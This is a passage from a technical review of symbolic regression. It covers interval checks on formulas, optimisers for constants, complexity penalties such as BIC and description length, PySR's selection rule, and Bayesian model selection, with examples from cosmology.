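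Dick studied how the interval check affects the search. The first target was x₁ to the power x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, no power operator available and 20 training points per run. With unprotected operators, 82 of 100 runs failed to find a meaningful solution, and protected operators also performed badly. A third version ran the interval check on every new formula and gave the lowest possible fitness to any that failed. This version predicted new points better, but its training error fell more slowly. The proportion of invalid formulas in the population hardly declined over the run, because crossover and mutation kept producing more of them. For example, a valid piece of a formula can make the whole formula invalid when it becomes a denominator. Invalid formulas took up places in the population, which left selection with fewer usable parents.

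The check also ruled out a correct formula, exp(x₂ log x₁), which some runs without the check found. This formula equals the target whenever x₁ is above zero, but the stated range of x₁ included zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

Dick then built the intervals into the search operators. When creating a tree, the program built the branches first and then chose an operator that was safe for their ranges. After each crossover or mutation, it recomputed the ranges from just above the altered piece up to the root. Wherever a range was undefined, it tried other operators until one worked. On most of eight further problems, training error fell faster than with checking alone, and errors on new data were usually slightly lower.

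On three of the eight, some formulas still made very bad predictions. Dick had estimated the input ranges from the training data, and in the worst case, a dataset on ozone, those estimates covered the test inputs poorly. He reran the four most troublesome problems with ranges from earlier work or from the whole dataset, and the destructive overfitting disappeared. The whole dataset includes the test points, so the rerun shows what correct ranges can achieve, but a user may not have them. Dick argues that they are often easy to find. For example, a person's age cannot be negative.

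Later tools apply interval arithmetic at different stages. The program in *Recent advances in the SISSO method* (2023) never generates an expression that would be undefined within the user's stated input ranges, but if the user states none, it treats every operation as safe. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023), which evolves short programs to compute functions such as 2ˣ, applies interval arithmetic after the search to prove error bounds for the best programs. This leaves the search unrestricted and would still expose a hidden pole before anyone used the result.

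### When the right structure gets the wrong constants

A faulty evaluation can also make the intended law look worse than it is. Suppose the data come from y = sin(10x), with x spread evenly from 0 to 2π, and the search tries the correct structure, a sin(bx). For positive b outside the interval from 9.5 to 10.5, R² never exceeds about 0.05, even with the best possible a. R² has only small local peaks there, such as one of about 0.001 near b = 1.25. A local optimiser only follows falling error, so it can easily stop at that peak if it starts at b = 1. The search would then rank the law below a straight line, which has an R² of 0.006 on the same data. Doubling the range of x helps to tell equations apart, but it also halves the width of the interval around b = 10 where the fit is good, which can make the correct equation harder to fit.

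Division causes similar trouble. Garmaev and colleagues analyse a program that fits 1/(x + a) to data from 1/x, where the right answer is a = 0. Each data point contributes a term proportional to a/(x(x + a)³) to the slope of the squared error. If the program starts at a = 1, the points between −1 and 0 contribute with the opposite sign to all the others. The contributions partly cancel, so the slope does not consistently point towards the answer. If there is a data point at x = −0.5, the error also becomes infinite at a = 0.5, between the starting value and the answer. Garmaev and colleagues let constants take complex values during fitting so that the optimiser can go around such obstacles, and they add a small penalty that pulls the constants back towards real numbers.

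Wang and colleagues call the general problem "Good Structure, Bad Score". Their optimiser, SAGE-Fit, published in May 2026, searches only for the constants that ordinary least squares cannot find directly. In a sin(bx + c) + d, for example, least squares gives the best a and d for any given b and c, so only b and c require a search. SAGE-Fit draws 100 trial pairs of b and c and computes the predictions for each. It selects the pair with the lowest error, then adds seven more, each time choosing the pair whose predictions differ most from those already selected. It compares predictions rather than constants because different constants can give the same function, as in sin(x) and sin(x + 2π). Finally, it refines all eight pairs and keeps the best.

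In the test of BFGS on 200 candidates, a single start left 70% of them with an error more than three times the lowest that any of the four fitters reached. Using several starts reduced this share to 54.5%. SAGE-Fit reduced it to 9.5%, or 15% with randomly chosen starting points. SAGE-Fit took a median of 0.57 seconds per candidate, compared with 0.16 for a single start of BFGS. The test somewhat favours SAGE-Fit, because some candidates entered the test set only after refitting had made them competitive.

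Wang and colleagues also put SAGE-Fit inside four complete systems and gave each half an hour per problem. The systems were PySR; uDSR, which uses a neural network to guide its search; and LaSR and LLM-SR, which use language models. The researchers also refitted the original systems' final equations with SAGE-Fit, so any remaining difference came from the search. The table shows how often each system found the correct structure, first with its original optimiser and then with SAGE-Fit.

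| System | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Materials science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 2.8% → 8.3% | 13.0% → 29.2% | 0% → 2.3% | 4% → 16% |
| uDSR | 11.1% → 13.9% | 0% → 4.2% | 0% → 2.3% | 0% → 0% |
| LaSR | 2.8% → 5.6% | 0% → 16.7% | 2.3% → 6.8% | 0% → 4% |
| LLM-SR | 8.3% → 11.1% | 16.7% → 20.8% | 4.5% → 11.4% | 4% → 8% |

Fifteen of the sixteen figures rose, but many of the gains amount to one or two problems. On the 36 chemistry problems, for example, PySR went from one correct structure to three. On the 25 materials science problems, 47.8% of the candidates that LLM-SR's original search discarded would have beaten the equation it held at the time. The new optimiser cut the final error on these problems by a median of more than five orders of magnitude. However, better fitting mostly led the search to wrong equations that were more accurate, and the number of correct structures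 rose only from one to two.

### Constants that fit one sample too well

A weak optimiser can unintentionally limit how long formulas grow during a search. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (Billa, Guidetti and Mandreoli, 2026) cites a benchmark in which formulas could stay artificially short, because extra constants bring little advantage when the optimiser cannot tune them. A strong optimiser removes this limit and can also make a wrong structure competitive by tuning its constants to the peculiarities of one sample.

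Their remedy is to fit each structure separately on five equal parts of the data, average the five sets of constants, and score the structure with the averages. The parts contain different mixes of input values. The right structure has the same best constants in every part, apart from noise, so averaging barely changes its score. A wrong structure usually needs different constants in different parts. Suppose the law is y = x² for x between 0 and 2, and the candidate is bx. The best b is 0.75 on the lower half of the range and 1.61 on the upper half, which average to 1.18. This average gives a mean squared error of 0.34 over all the data, compared with 0.20 for the best single value, 1.5. For the correct structure, bx², both halves give b = 1. A candidate with a hidden pole should also score worse, since only one of the five parts contains the data point that the pole was tuned to.

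Some wrong structures escape the penalty. A constant formula does, for example, because the means of five equal parts average to the overall mean. On synthetic problems and ten real datasets, Billa and colleagues report better recovery of the target functions and a better balance of accuracy and length than with ordinary fitting. Repeating the ordinary fit from several starting points did not produce the same benefit. However, they counted a function as recovered if its R² on noise-free test data was above 0.99, and the polynomial that imitates two sines would pass that test on inputs between −1 and 1.

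## How complexity penalties restrain a search and how they are gamed

A complexity penalty is the usual defence against formulas that fit noise. A longer formula scores better only if it reduces the error enough to offset the added penalty. What the penalty counts and how large it is determine which wrong equations can still score best.

### Counting nodes and counting constants

The most common measure of complexity is the number of nodes in the expression tree. The formula a + bx has five: the addition, a, the multiplication, b and x. PySR counts nodes by default, but the user can give any operator, variable or constant a different weight. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, argues that the best definition of a simple expression is whichever one the user finds most interpretable. His example is the dilogarithm, a function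 that seems ordinary to a particle physicist but very odd to a fluid dynamicist.

The traditional way to use the count is to add it to the error at a fixed price:

total = error + price × number of nodes.

According to PySR's *API Reference*, the penalty for length is zero unless the user sets it. By default, the program instead caps formulas at 30 nodes and multiplies each candidate's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent candidates of the same size. This spreads the search over all sizes, but it doesn't penalize length itself, and when most recent candidates are short, short formulas receive the larger penalty.

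Statisticians usually measure complexity by counting fitted constants. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 per constant to −2 log(likelihood), and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds log n per constant, where n is the number of data points. For Gaussian noise of known variance σ², −2 log(likelihood) is the total squared error divided by σ², plus a fixed amount. An extra constant therefore improves the AIC if it lowers the total squared error by more than 2σ², and the BIC if it lowers the error by more than σ² log n, which is 4.6σ² for 100 points.

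With 100 data points, a useless term added to a linear formula passes the BIC threshold about 3% of the time. If a search tries 100 independent useless terms, at least one will pass about 96% of the time. Both criteria penalize the number of constants in the final formula but not the number of formulas the search tried.

### The price of a symbol in one published reward

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression*, use a neural network, trained beforehand on synthetic equations, to write formulas symbol by symbol. A tree search looks ahead to complete formulas and scores them with the reward

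1/(1 + NMSE) + λ exp(−l/L),

where l is the number of symbols and L is the greatest length allowed, 200 in their experiments. They recommend λ = 0.1.

With these values, an exact law of 30 symbols scores 1 + 0.1e^(−0.15) = 1.0861. A formula of 10 symbols gets 0.1e^(−0.05) = 0.0951 for its length, so it outranks the law if 1/(1 + NMSE) is above 0.9909, which requires an NMSE below about 0.9%. For data that average zero, this is equivalent to an R² above 0.991. Even a perfect search would then return the short formula, so scoring the intended law shows that the fault lies in the score.

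More data would not help, because neither term of the reward depends on the number of points. By contrast, the drop in mean squared error needed to offset the BIC penalty shrinks as data accumulate. It is σ² log n/n per constant, or 4.6% of the noise variance at 100 points and 0.09% at 10,000.

A fixed complexity penalty can also be too small. Suppose noise makes up 20% of the variance of y and there are 50 points. Fitting a useless constant then lowers the NMSE by 0.004 on average, which raises the reward by about 0.0028. Near a length of 30, each extra symbol lowers the reward by 0.00043, so the gain offsets the penalty for six symbols, and a useless term such as + cx₂ adds only four.

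The reward has another weakness. Shojaee and colleagues define NMSE as the mean squared error divided by the mean of y², not by the variance of y, so the choice of unit can decide which equation wins unless the program centres y first. If temperatures average 300 kelvin with a standard deviation of 10, the constant formula 300 has an NMSE of 0.11% and scores 1.098, more than the exact 30-symbol law. In degrees Celsius, the same temperatures average about 27, so the constant's NMSE is about 12% and it scores 0.99.

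Shojaee and colleagues tried four values of λ. The table shows some of their results alongside the break-even error, below which a 10-symbol formula outranks an exact 30-symbol one, calculated as above. For the Feynman set (119 physics equations) and the Strogatz set (14 equations from nonlinear dynamics), it gives the share or number of formulas with a test R² above 0.99. For 400 synthetic functions, it gives the share of formulas whose predictions were within 0.1% at 95% or more of the test points.

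| λ | Break-even NMSE | Feynman | Mean length, Feynman | Strogatz | Synthetic, within 0.1% | Mean length, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 95.2% | 84 | 13 of 14 | 33.3% | 67 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 94.9% | 57 | 11 of 14 | 21.3% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 92.4% | 50 | 10 of 14 | 18.4% | 37 |
| 1 | 10% | 91.6% | 47 | 8 of 14 | 17.6% | 36 |

On the Feynman equations, λ = 0.1 makes the formulas a third shorter with little apparent loss of accuracy, since nearly as many pass. On the synthetic functions, the share with R² above 0.99 rose slightly, from 70.2% to 70.8%, but the share within 0.1% fell by more than a third. This fall is expected from the arithmetic, because removing an error of a few tenths of a percent improves the score by less than the penalty for the added symbols. A threshold of R² = 0.99 is too coarse to show the loss. The penalty did help when the inputs were more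 than eight times as spread out as in training. Without it, the formulas predicted relatively poorly on those inputs, although they fitted the training data best.

### Choosing from a Pareto front

A program that keeps a Pareto front does not have to set a penalty for complexity during the search, but the user or a rule must still pick one equation at the end. PySR's default rule, called "best", discards every equation whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front. From the rest, it returns the equation with the largest drop in log error per added node, compared with the next simpler equation on the front.

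Suppose the front has errors of 1.0 at 3 nodes, 0.5 at 5, 0.01 at 15 and 0.009 at 17. From each equation to the next, the natural log of the error falls by 0.35, 0.39 and 0.05 per added node. Only the last two equations are within the limit of 0.0135, so the rule returns the one with 15 nodes, which has the larger fall of the two. Most people would choose the same equation by eye.

However, the limit of 1.5 can remove the right equation. If the true law is a straight line, its average training error on ten noisy points is 0.8σ², while that of a linear formula with six constants is 0.4σ², so the limit typically removes the line. With noise-free data, the true law's only error is rounding error. If that error is 2 × 10⁻¹³ for a short form of the law and 1 × 10⁻¹³ for a longer form, the limit removes the short one.

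Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested this rule with two very simple targets, the constant 31 described earlier and the straight line y = −2.3 + 4.1x. For each target they used all twelve combinations of 10, 100 or 1,000 points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.5, 5 or 50. They gave the data to PySR with its default settings and to the Bayesian machine scientist.

When the true formula was a straight line, PySR found it at low noise. At high noise, PySR overfitted dramatically, even with many points, and the gap between its formula and the true line was not always small compared with the noise. The Bayesian program generally found the line. At high noise it sometimes returned a simpler formula, but the gap was very small compared with the noise, so predictions would hardly have suffered. When the true formula was a constant, the Bayesian program found it in all twelve cases and PySR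 never did.

The constant is the simplest formula on the front, so the rule has no fall in error to measure for it, as it does for every other equation. With 1,000 points, the front might have errors of 0.999 for the constant, 0.998 at 5 nodes and 0.994 at 9. All the improvement is noise, and all three equations are well within the limit of 1.5. The falls per node are 0.00025 and 0.001, so the rule returns the formula with 9 nodes. BIC would keep the constant, because the drop from 0.999 to 0.994 lowers BIC by 1,000 × log(0.999/0.994) = 5.0, while even one extra constant adds log 1,000 = 6.9.

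Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also give a more general reason for the overfitting. They compare the squared error with the Bayesian score, which adds a penalty of ½ log n for each constant. Leaving out that penalty amounts to assuming in advance that each additional constant makes a structure √n times more plausible, or about 32 times for n = 1,000 data points. The argument concerns choosing by error alone, so it applies only partly to the elbow rule, which also takes length into account.

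One possible objection is that the experiment tested a set of defaults. The search itself had found the constant. PySR's *Features and Options* explains that the program returns the whole table of equations with their errors and sizes. A user can choose a different equation, apply BIC to the table, set a penalty per node or define a new score. PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* treats the default settings as only the first step.

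The reply is fair to the software, but the other two built-in selection rules would not have returned the constant either. "Accuracy" takes the equation with the lowest error, and "score" uses the same falls per node without the limit of 1.5. Switching between built-in rules is therefore not enough for a user who wants the program to be able to report no relationship. One fix would be to put y = 0 at the start of the front as a formula with no nodes, so that the constant 31 would show a large fall in error. This would make no difference for data that average zero.

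### Fitting any data with one constant

The number of constants is a good measure of an equation's complexity only if each constant adds a limited amount of flexibility. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites the standard counterexample, the family sin(ax), which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which a family can produce every possible pattern of signs.

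Suppose the inputs are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the wanted signs are plus, minus, plus. If a = 101π, then ax is 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, so sin(ax) is positive, negative and positive. For minus, plus, minus, a = 1011π works. In general, a/π is 1 plus a power of ten for each minus sign: 10 for the input 0.1, 100 for 0.01 and 1,000 for 0.001. Each further input needs one more digit in a/π, but the formula stays the same length.

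This flexibility depends on where the data are. At the evenly spaced inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, no value of a gives the signs plus, plus, minus, plus. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, removes this limitation with a formula that reproduces any list of values between 0 and 1 at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α).

The number τ sets the precision, in binary digits per value, and α contains the data.

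A simpler version of his method stores the values 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 in one number. In two binary digits each, they are 11, 01 and 10, which join to make the binary number 0.110110, or 0.84375 in decimal. The first two binary digits after the point give the first value. Multiplying the number by 4 and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.375, whose first two binary digits, 01, give the second value. Repeating this step leaves 0.5, the third value. In the smooth formula, the sine removes the whole-number part because it repeats after every full turn.

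The formula can be written as sin²(c·bˣ), with b = 2^τ and c = arcsin √α. In this form it has seven nodes and two constants, so it is within PySR's limit of 30 nodes, and BIC would penalise it less than a quadratic, which has three constants. Yet it captures no pattern in the data, because α stores the values without compressing them. Boué writes that no generalisation can be expected for this reason, and beyond the last stored value the output depends on whatever digits of α follow.

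The limited precision of ordinary arithmetic prevents this on a large scale. To store 1,000 values at eight bits each, α needs 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits, and Boué had to use a special library for numbers that long. A constant at PySR's default 32-bit precision has 24 significant bits, enough for three such values. The right α would also be very hard to find with a local optimiser, for the same reason as the frequency in sin(10x). The milder danger in an ordinary search is that a formula fits a few extra data points through finely tuned digits. The hidden pole at 0.5001, for example, corrects the fit at one measurement only because its last digit puts it so close to that measurement.

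### Charging for digits

This exploit fails if the score penalizes the number of digits in a constant as well as its presence. Boué's α takes 8,000 binary digits to write, exactly as many as a plain list of the 1,000 values, so the formula does not shorten the description. A real law does, because the description might need only two constants of three digits each, plus the differences between the law's predictions and the data.

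A program that charged for every digit it stored would treat all constants alike, because a computer stores 3 and 3.1415927 at the same precision. The charge should instead cover the digits that matter, those that cannot be changed without making the fit worse. The description length that Soltani and colleagues tested does this with the Fisher information, I, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls when a constant moves away from its best value. Roughly speaking, 1/√I is the constant's margin of error. Apart from a small fixed term, the charge for a constant θ is

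log(|θ|√I),

the logarithm of the constant's size divided by its margin of error. The score also charges for every node, at the logarithm of the number of distinct symbols in the formula. (The next section derives the description length.)

For the target of 31, with 1,000 points and a noise level of 5, the margin of error is 5/√1,000 = 0.16. The constant is 196 times as large, so its penalty is log 196 = 5.3 nats, or 7.6 bits, a little over two decimal digits. In Boué's formula, the prediction for the last of 1,000 values changes by roughly 2^7992 per unit change in α. With a tolerance of 2⁻⁸ for each value, the penalty for α is about 8,000 bits. On the same scale, the BIC penalty is 5 bits for any constant fitted to 1,000 points.

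Soltani and colleagues compared the criteria on their pools, which each contained one true formula and 100 altered versions with lower training error. The table shows the true formula's average rank over the seven targets, where 1 is best and 101 is worst.

| Criterion | Average rank of the true formula | Best rank on any target |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 61.7 | 21 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2 |
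| Description length | 5.1 | 2 |

Penalizing complexity in any way worked far better than not penalizing it, and penalizing digits worked slightly better than counting constants. But no criterion ranked the true formula first for any target. The test was hard because every rival had been selected for fitting better than the true formula, though Soltani and colleagues made it easier by giving these criteria the true noise level, which users seldom know. On one target, the description-length criterion penalized complexity too heavily and favoured formulas too simple to capture the shape of the data.

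Results on real data are less encouraging. Soltani and colleagues cite a study by Ramlan and colleagues that compared training error, AIC, BIC, description length and PySR's score on 20 real datasets. None of these criteria was reliable across all the datasets. Those that gave most weight to accuracy tended to overfit, and those that gave most weight to simplicity tended to underfit. This may be because the noise in real data does not follow the distribution the criteria assume.

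### Simplicity depends on the language

A description length is the length of a message in a code that the user chooses. The function tanh(x) takes two symbols if tanh is among the allowed operators. Without it, the shortest obvious form is 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1), which takes ten. In the reward used by Shojaee and colleagues, those eight extra symbols lower the score as much as an NMSE of 0.4% does. Similarly, x² takes three symbols as x·x but two with a squaring operator.

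In a paper on why neural networks generalise, Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no individual model is simple independently of the encoding, because the same hypothesis can be short in one encoding and long in another. Counting parameters does not avoid the problem, because describing a family of functions by particular parameters is itself a choice of encoding.

Some argue that classical learning theory supports a preference for simple classes of models, not simple individual models. Its guarantees depend on how flexibly the whole class can fit data, so a small class of complicated formulas gets the same guarantee as an equally limited class of short ones. The same is true of the bound by Nomura and colleagues, which depends on the number of allowed structures, T, through log T. On this view, a length limit protects against chance fits because there are few short formulas, and it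 would do so even if the true laws of nature did not tend to be short.

The penalty's protection holds if the user fixes the operators and their weights before looking at the results. A user who adds an operator because it shortens a promising formula has in effect searched through more formulas than the final list contains, and the penalty does not account for the extra ones.

The dependence on language is sometimes useful. Cranmer's dilogarithm shows that a specialist can use the weights to express real knowledge, since a function that is common in a field's theories may be a good guess for its next law. The choice of language also matters less as data accumulate. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out that the preference for one structure over another stays fixed while the evidence from the data grows in proportion to the number of points, so the evidence eventually outweighs the preference,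 provided the true structure was not ruled out at the start. With few or noisy points, the language can still determine which equation is selected.

### Removing constants after the search

Complexity penalties depend on how an expression is written, and searches often produce expressions with redundant parts. In θ₁θ₂x, only the product θ₁θ₂ affects the predictions, but a penalty on the number of constants counts both. A correct law written this way can score worse than a wrong equation written more compactly. Algebraic simplification removes such redundancy without changing any prediction, but it cannot remove a small term that fits noise.

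Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, describe a procedure for removing both, which they call Fisher-geometric pruning. It starts from a finished formula and looks for constants that the data do not need. Besides duplicates such as θ₁θ₂, it tests for three situations:

- A constant may be compatible with zero, so that everything it multiplies can go.
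- A constant may have drifted towards infinity. In e^(θ₁x + θ₂) with positive x, a very negative θ₁ makes the whole term vanish. Setting θ₁ to zero instead would leave behind a spurious constant, e^(θ₂).
- Two constants may be equal, or equal with opposite signs, as far as the data can tell, so that one can replace both.

To test a constant against zero, the procedure uses the Fisher information and marks the constant as a candidate for removal if it is less than four margins of error from zero. The program then makes the substitution, simplifies the formula, refits the remaining constants and measures the prediction error by cross-validation. It fits the formula on seven eighths of the data, tests it on the remaining eighth, and repeats this for all eight parts. It accepts a removal if the error rises by no more than 10%. If several removals do about equally well, it uses BIC to choose one.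 The cycle repeats until no removal passes.

Earlier methods of this kind focus on the constants to which the predictions are least sensitive. Guidetti and colleagues argue that this overlooks a common case in evolved formulas, where a branch could strongly affect the predictions but has a coefficient near zero. The predictions are very sensitive to that coefficient, but fitting it to the data gives zero, so the branch can be removed safely.

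The main decision uses cross-validation because a count of constants misses some kinds of overfitting. A formula with few constants can fit the data only because it has a near-pole or two large terms that almost cancel. Refitting the constants on part of the data tends to disrupt the near-pole or the cancellation, which raises the prediction error on the held-out data.

Guidetti and colleagues tested the procedure on ten constructed problems and on whole Pareto fronts that genetic programming produced for two synthetic targets with ten inputs, five of them irrelevant. They report that the formulas became substantially shorter and predicted new data as well as before, often better. Of the five variants they compared, including one that could only set constants to zero and one that relied on BIC alone, the full procedure most consistently made formulas both shorter and more accurate.

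Pruning can also remove part of the law. With 100 points, deleting a term whose coefficient is three margins of error from zero raises the training error by about 9%. Many statisticians would keep that term, but the procedure may delete it because the coefficient is within four margins and the rise is within the 10% tolerance. The tolerance resets after each accepted removal, so five removals could in principle raise the prediction error by 61%. Pruning also can only shorten the formula it receives. Guidetti and colleagues note that if neither that formula nor any reduced version of it is close to the truth, as when a logarithm has been fitted to quadratic data, the distinction between needed and unneeded constants no longer holds.

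## What Bayesian objectives correct and where they fail

In most programs, the user or developer chooses how heavily to penalize complexity. Bayesian methods instead calculate how probable each structure is given the data, which itself penalizes extra constants. Searches that use this score tend to overfit less, but they can still return wrong equations when the calculation rests on false assumptions or poor approximations.

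### From probability to a score

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a structure m given the data D is

p(m|D) = p(m) × p(D|m) / p(D).

Here p(m) is the structure prior, the plausibility of m before anyone looks at the data. The denominator p(D) is the same for every structure, so a comparison can ignore it. The remaining factor is the marginal likelihood,

p(D|m) = ∫ p(D|m, θ) p(θ|m) dθ,

which averages the probability of the data over all values of the constants θ, weighted by a prior p(θ|m) on the constants.

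An error score uses only the best-fitting constants, while the marginal likelihood averages over all their possible values, including those that fit badly. Suppose a structure has one constant, which could lie anywhere in a range of width W, and the data are reasonably probable only if it lies in a much narrower range of width w. The marginal likelihood is then roughly the best likelihood times w/W. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) calls this ratio the Occam factor. With N data points, w shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so each constant lowers the log marginal likelihood by ½ log N plus an amount that does not depend on N.

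The Laplace approximation extends this to several constants. It replaces the likelihood near its peak with a bell curve of the same height and curvature, whose integral is known:

log p(D|m) ≈ log p(D|m, θ̂) + log p(θ̂|m) + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log det I.

Here θ̂ stands for the best-fitting constants, k is their number, and I is the Fisher information, now a matrix that describes the curvature in every direction. Each entry of I grows in proportion to N, so log det I grows as k log N. Dropping every term that does not grow with N leaves log p(D|m, θ̂) − (k/2) log N, which is the BIC multiplied by −½. Adding the structure prior and reversing the sign gives the score that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend, where lower is better:

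−log p(D|m, θ̂) + (k/2) log N − log p(m).

For Gaussian noise of unknown size, the first term is (N/2) log(mean squared error) plus a fixed amount. (Their formula has k + 1 in place of k because it counts the noise level as a constant, which adds the same amount to every structure.)

For p(m), their program uses a prior that reproduces how often each operator appears in a collection of published formulas and how much that number varies between formulas. Giving every structure the same prior probability would put almost all the weight on long formulas, because there are exponentially more of them than short ones.

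### The same score as the length of a message

An efficient code gives an outcome of probability p a message of length −log p, in nats if the logarithm is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The most probable structure therefore also gives the shortest description of the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents this as a two-part message, in which the first part encodes a hypothesis and the second encodes the data using that hypothesis.

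Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, calculate the length of such a message for an equation. A tree with s nodes and n distinct symbols takes s log n nats. Each constant must then be stated to some precision. If the sender rounds a constant θ to the nearest multiple of Δ, its size takes log(|θ|/Δ) nats and its sign takes log 2. Coarser rounding shortens this part of the message but worsens the fit. The squared rounding error averages Δ²/12, which lengthens the description of the data by IΔ²/24, where I is the Fisher information for that constant. The total is shortest when Δ = √(12/I), and the constant then costs

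log(|θ|√I) − 0.05 nats.

This is the penalty on digits described earlier. In the example of the constant 31, with 1,000 points and a noise level of 5, the best Δ is 0.55, so a sender should round the constant to about the nearest half.

Grünwald points out that there is only one reasonable code for the data given a hypothesis, but no natural code for the hypotheses. Choosing a code for the hypotheses amounts to choosing a prior over structures. For example, if each node adds log n to the code length, each additional node makes a structure n times less plausible under the prior.

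### Ten thousand useless terms

With 100 data points, the penalty for an extra constant is ½ ln 100 = 2.3 nats. The fit term is 50 × ln(mean squared error), so adding the constant improves the score if it cuts the squared error by more than 4.5%. A useless term in the equation gains about half a nat on average by fitting noise, and only the roughly 3% mentioned earlier gain more than the penalty.

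If a search tries 10,000 independent useless terms, around 320 will improve the fit by more than the 2.3-nat penalty, and the best will typically gain about 7.6 nats by chance. Subtracting the penalty leaves a gain of 5.3 nats, so the formula containing that term appears about 200 times as probable as the true law.

The structure prior can correct for the size of the search, which BIC ignores. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 10,000 terms, each term carries a further penalty of ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, and a useless term must improve the log-likelihood by 11.5 nats to be selected. The chance that any of the 10,000 will be selected is then about 1.6%. A penalty per node has the same effect. In a language of ten symbols, there are 10,000 ways to fill four nodes, and the penalty for four nodes is 4 ln 10 = 9.2 nats. The correction depends on the number of formulas the language allows,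 so it works even if nobody counts how many the program tried.

### When more data leads to the law

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that the Bayesian score is consistent, meaning the probability of selecting the true law approaches one as the data grow. The evidence against a structure that cannot reproduce the law eventually outweighs any fixed prior. If a structure contains the law as a special case, the only penalty is ½ log N per extra constant, so protection against selecting it grows more slowly. The chance that the score accepts one useless constant falls from 3% at 100 points to 0.24% at 10,000 and 0.02% at a million.

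This guarantee holds only if the law is among the candidates. If it is not, more data can make the result longer. With enough data, any added term that brings the formula closer to the law improves the fit by more than the penalty for including it, so a program without a sine operator will return longer and longer approximations of a sine as the data grow.

The search must also generate the correct law before a Bayesian objective can select it. Bartlett and colleagues therefore fitted every one-variable formula of up to ten nodes that could be built from eight symbols. The 5.2 million valid trees reduced to 134,234 distinct formulas, of which 119,861 had constants to fit. Exhaustive search avoids missing any formula within those limits, but longer laws and laws with several inputs remain out of reach.

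Even when all the conditions hold, identifying the right equation can take a very large amount of data, as with the polynomial that approximates two sines between −1 and 1. With noise of 0.1, the right equation needs about 15,000 points in that interval to gain 2.3 nats over the polynomial, which equals the penalty for one constant at 100 points.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also make a stronger claim, that no other method can do better on average. This holds if the laws are drawn from the prior. Nobody knows how nature's laws are distributed, so for real problems the claim depends on how closely the prior matches that unknown distribution.

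### The noise level that hides the law

With a fixed number of points, enough noise makes the law unidentifiable. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues estimate where this happens by comparing the law with the simplest rival, a constant. Let V be the variance of the law's own values over the sampled range, k the number of its constants, and A the extra nats that the structure prior charges for the law. Under noise of standard deviation σ, the law improves the fit by (N/2) log(1 + V/σ²) on average and costs A + ((k − 1)/2) log N more than the constant. The two amounts are equal at

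σ = √( V / (exp[(2A + (k − 1) log N)/N] − 1) ).

Above this noise level, the constant has the shorter description on average. For V = 1, k = 3 and A = 10 nats, the noise level is about 1.7 with 100 points and 16 with 10,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it about ninefold.

The formula gives an upper bound, because another wrong equation may overtake the law before the constant does. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested it on two laws, with datasets of 25 to 400 points, and found that the share of datasets from which the law could be learned dropped near the predicted noise level. Below this limit, the selected equation was the law and predicted new points as well as the noise allowed. Far above it, the selected equation was usually trivial but still predicted about as well as possible, because noise accounted for nearly all the error. Predictions were noticeably worse than the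 best possible only near the limit.

They conclude that above the limit no method can identify the law from the data alone. That is true for a user whose knowledge matches the prior, but someone with a theory that makes the law more plausible has a smaller A and a higher limit. Reducing A from 10 to 2 raises the limit at 100 points from 1.7 to 2.7.

### Many equations with similar scores

Near the limit, many different equations have almost the same description length. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo call such a collection a Rashomon set and report that these sets are the norm for real data. Even the best equation may have a very low probability of being the law, so they recommend averaging the predictions of many equations drawn in proportion to their probability. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* suggests treating predictions with caution where the equations diverge and taking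 new measurements there.

Bartlett and colleagues found a set of formulas like this in cosmology. They searched for formulas that give the universe's expansion rate, H, as a function of x = 1 + z, where z is the redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. The standard model of cosmology gives the Friedmann equation, H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³. They fitted their formulas to 32 measurements of H from ageing galaxies and, separately, to 1,590 supernovae. More than thirty formulas had a shorter description than the Friedmann equation, which in its most compact form ranked 38th for the galaxies and 34th for the supernovae. The formula with the shortest description for the supernovae was H² = θ₀xˣ.

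The search was exhaustive, so the program had not missed the standard equation. If that equation is the law, the score ranked it too low on these data. The formula θ₀xˣ has five nodes and one constant, while the most compact Friedmann equation has seven nodes and two constants. Few physicists would expect xˣ in a law of nature, but the score penalizes formulas for each node, whether or not the combination is familiar. The score also leaves out the support that general relativity gives the Friedmann equation.

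Ranking by fit alone would have been much worse. A version of the Friedmann equation with a free exponent in place of 3, which must fit at least as well as the original, came 829th and 202nd by likelihood. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, reports similar results for gravity in galaxies and for the inflaton field, a proposed driver of the universe's earliest expansion. In all three problems, the method ranked many functions above the standard ones in the literature.

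### Priors learned from known formulas

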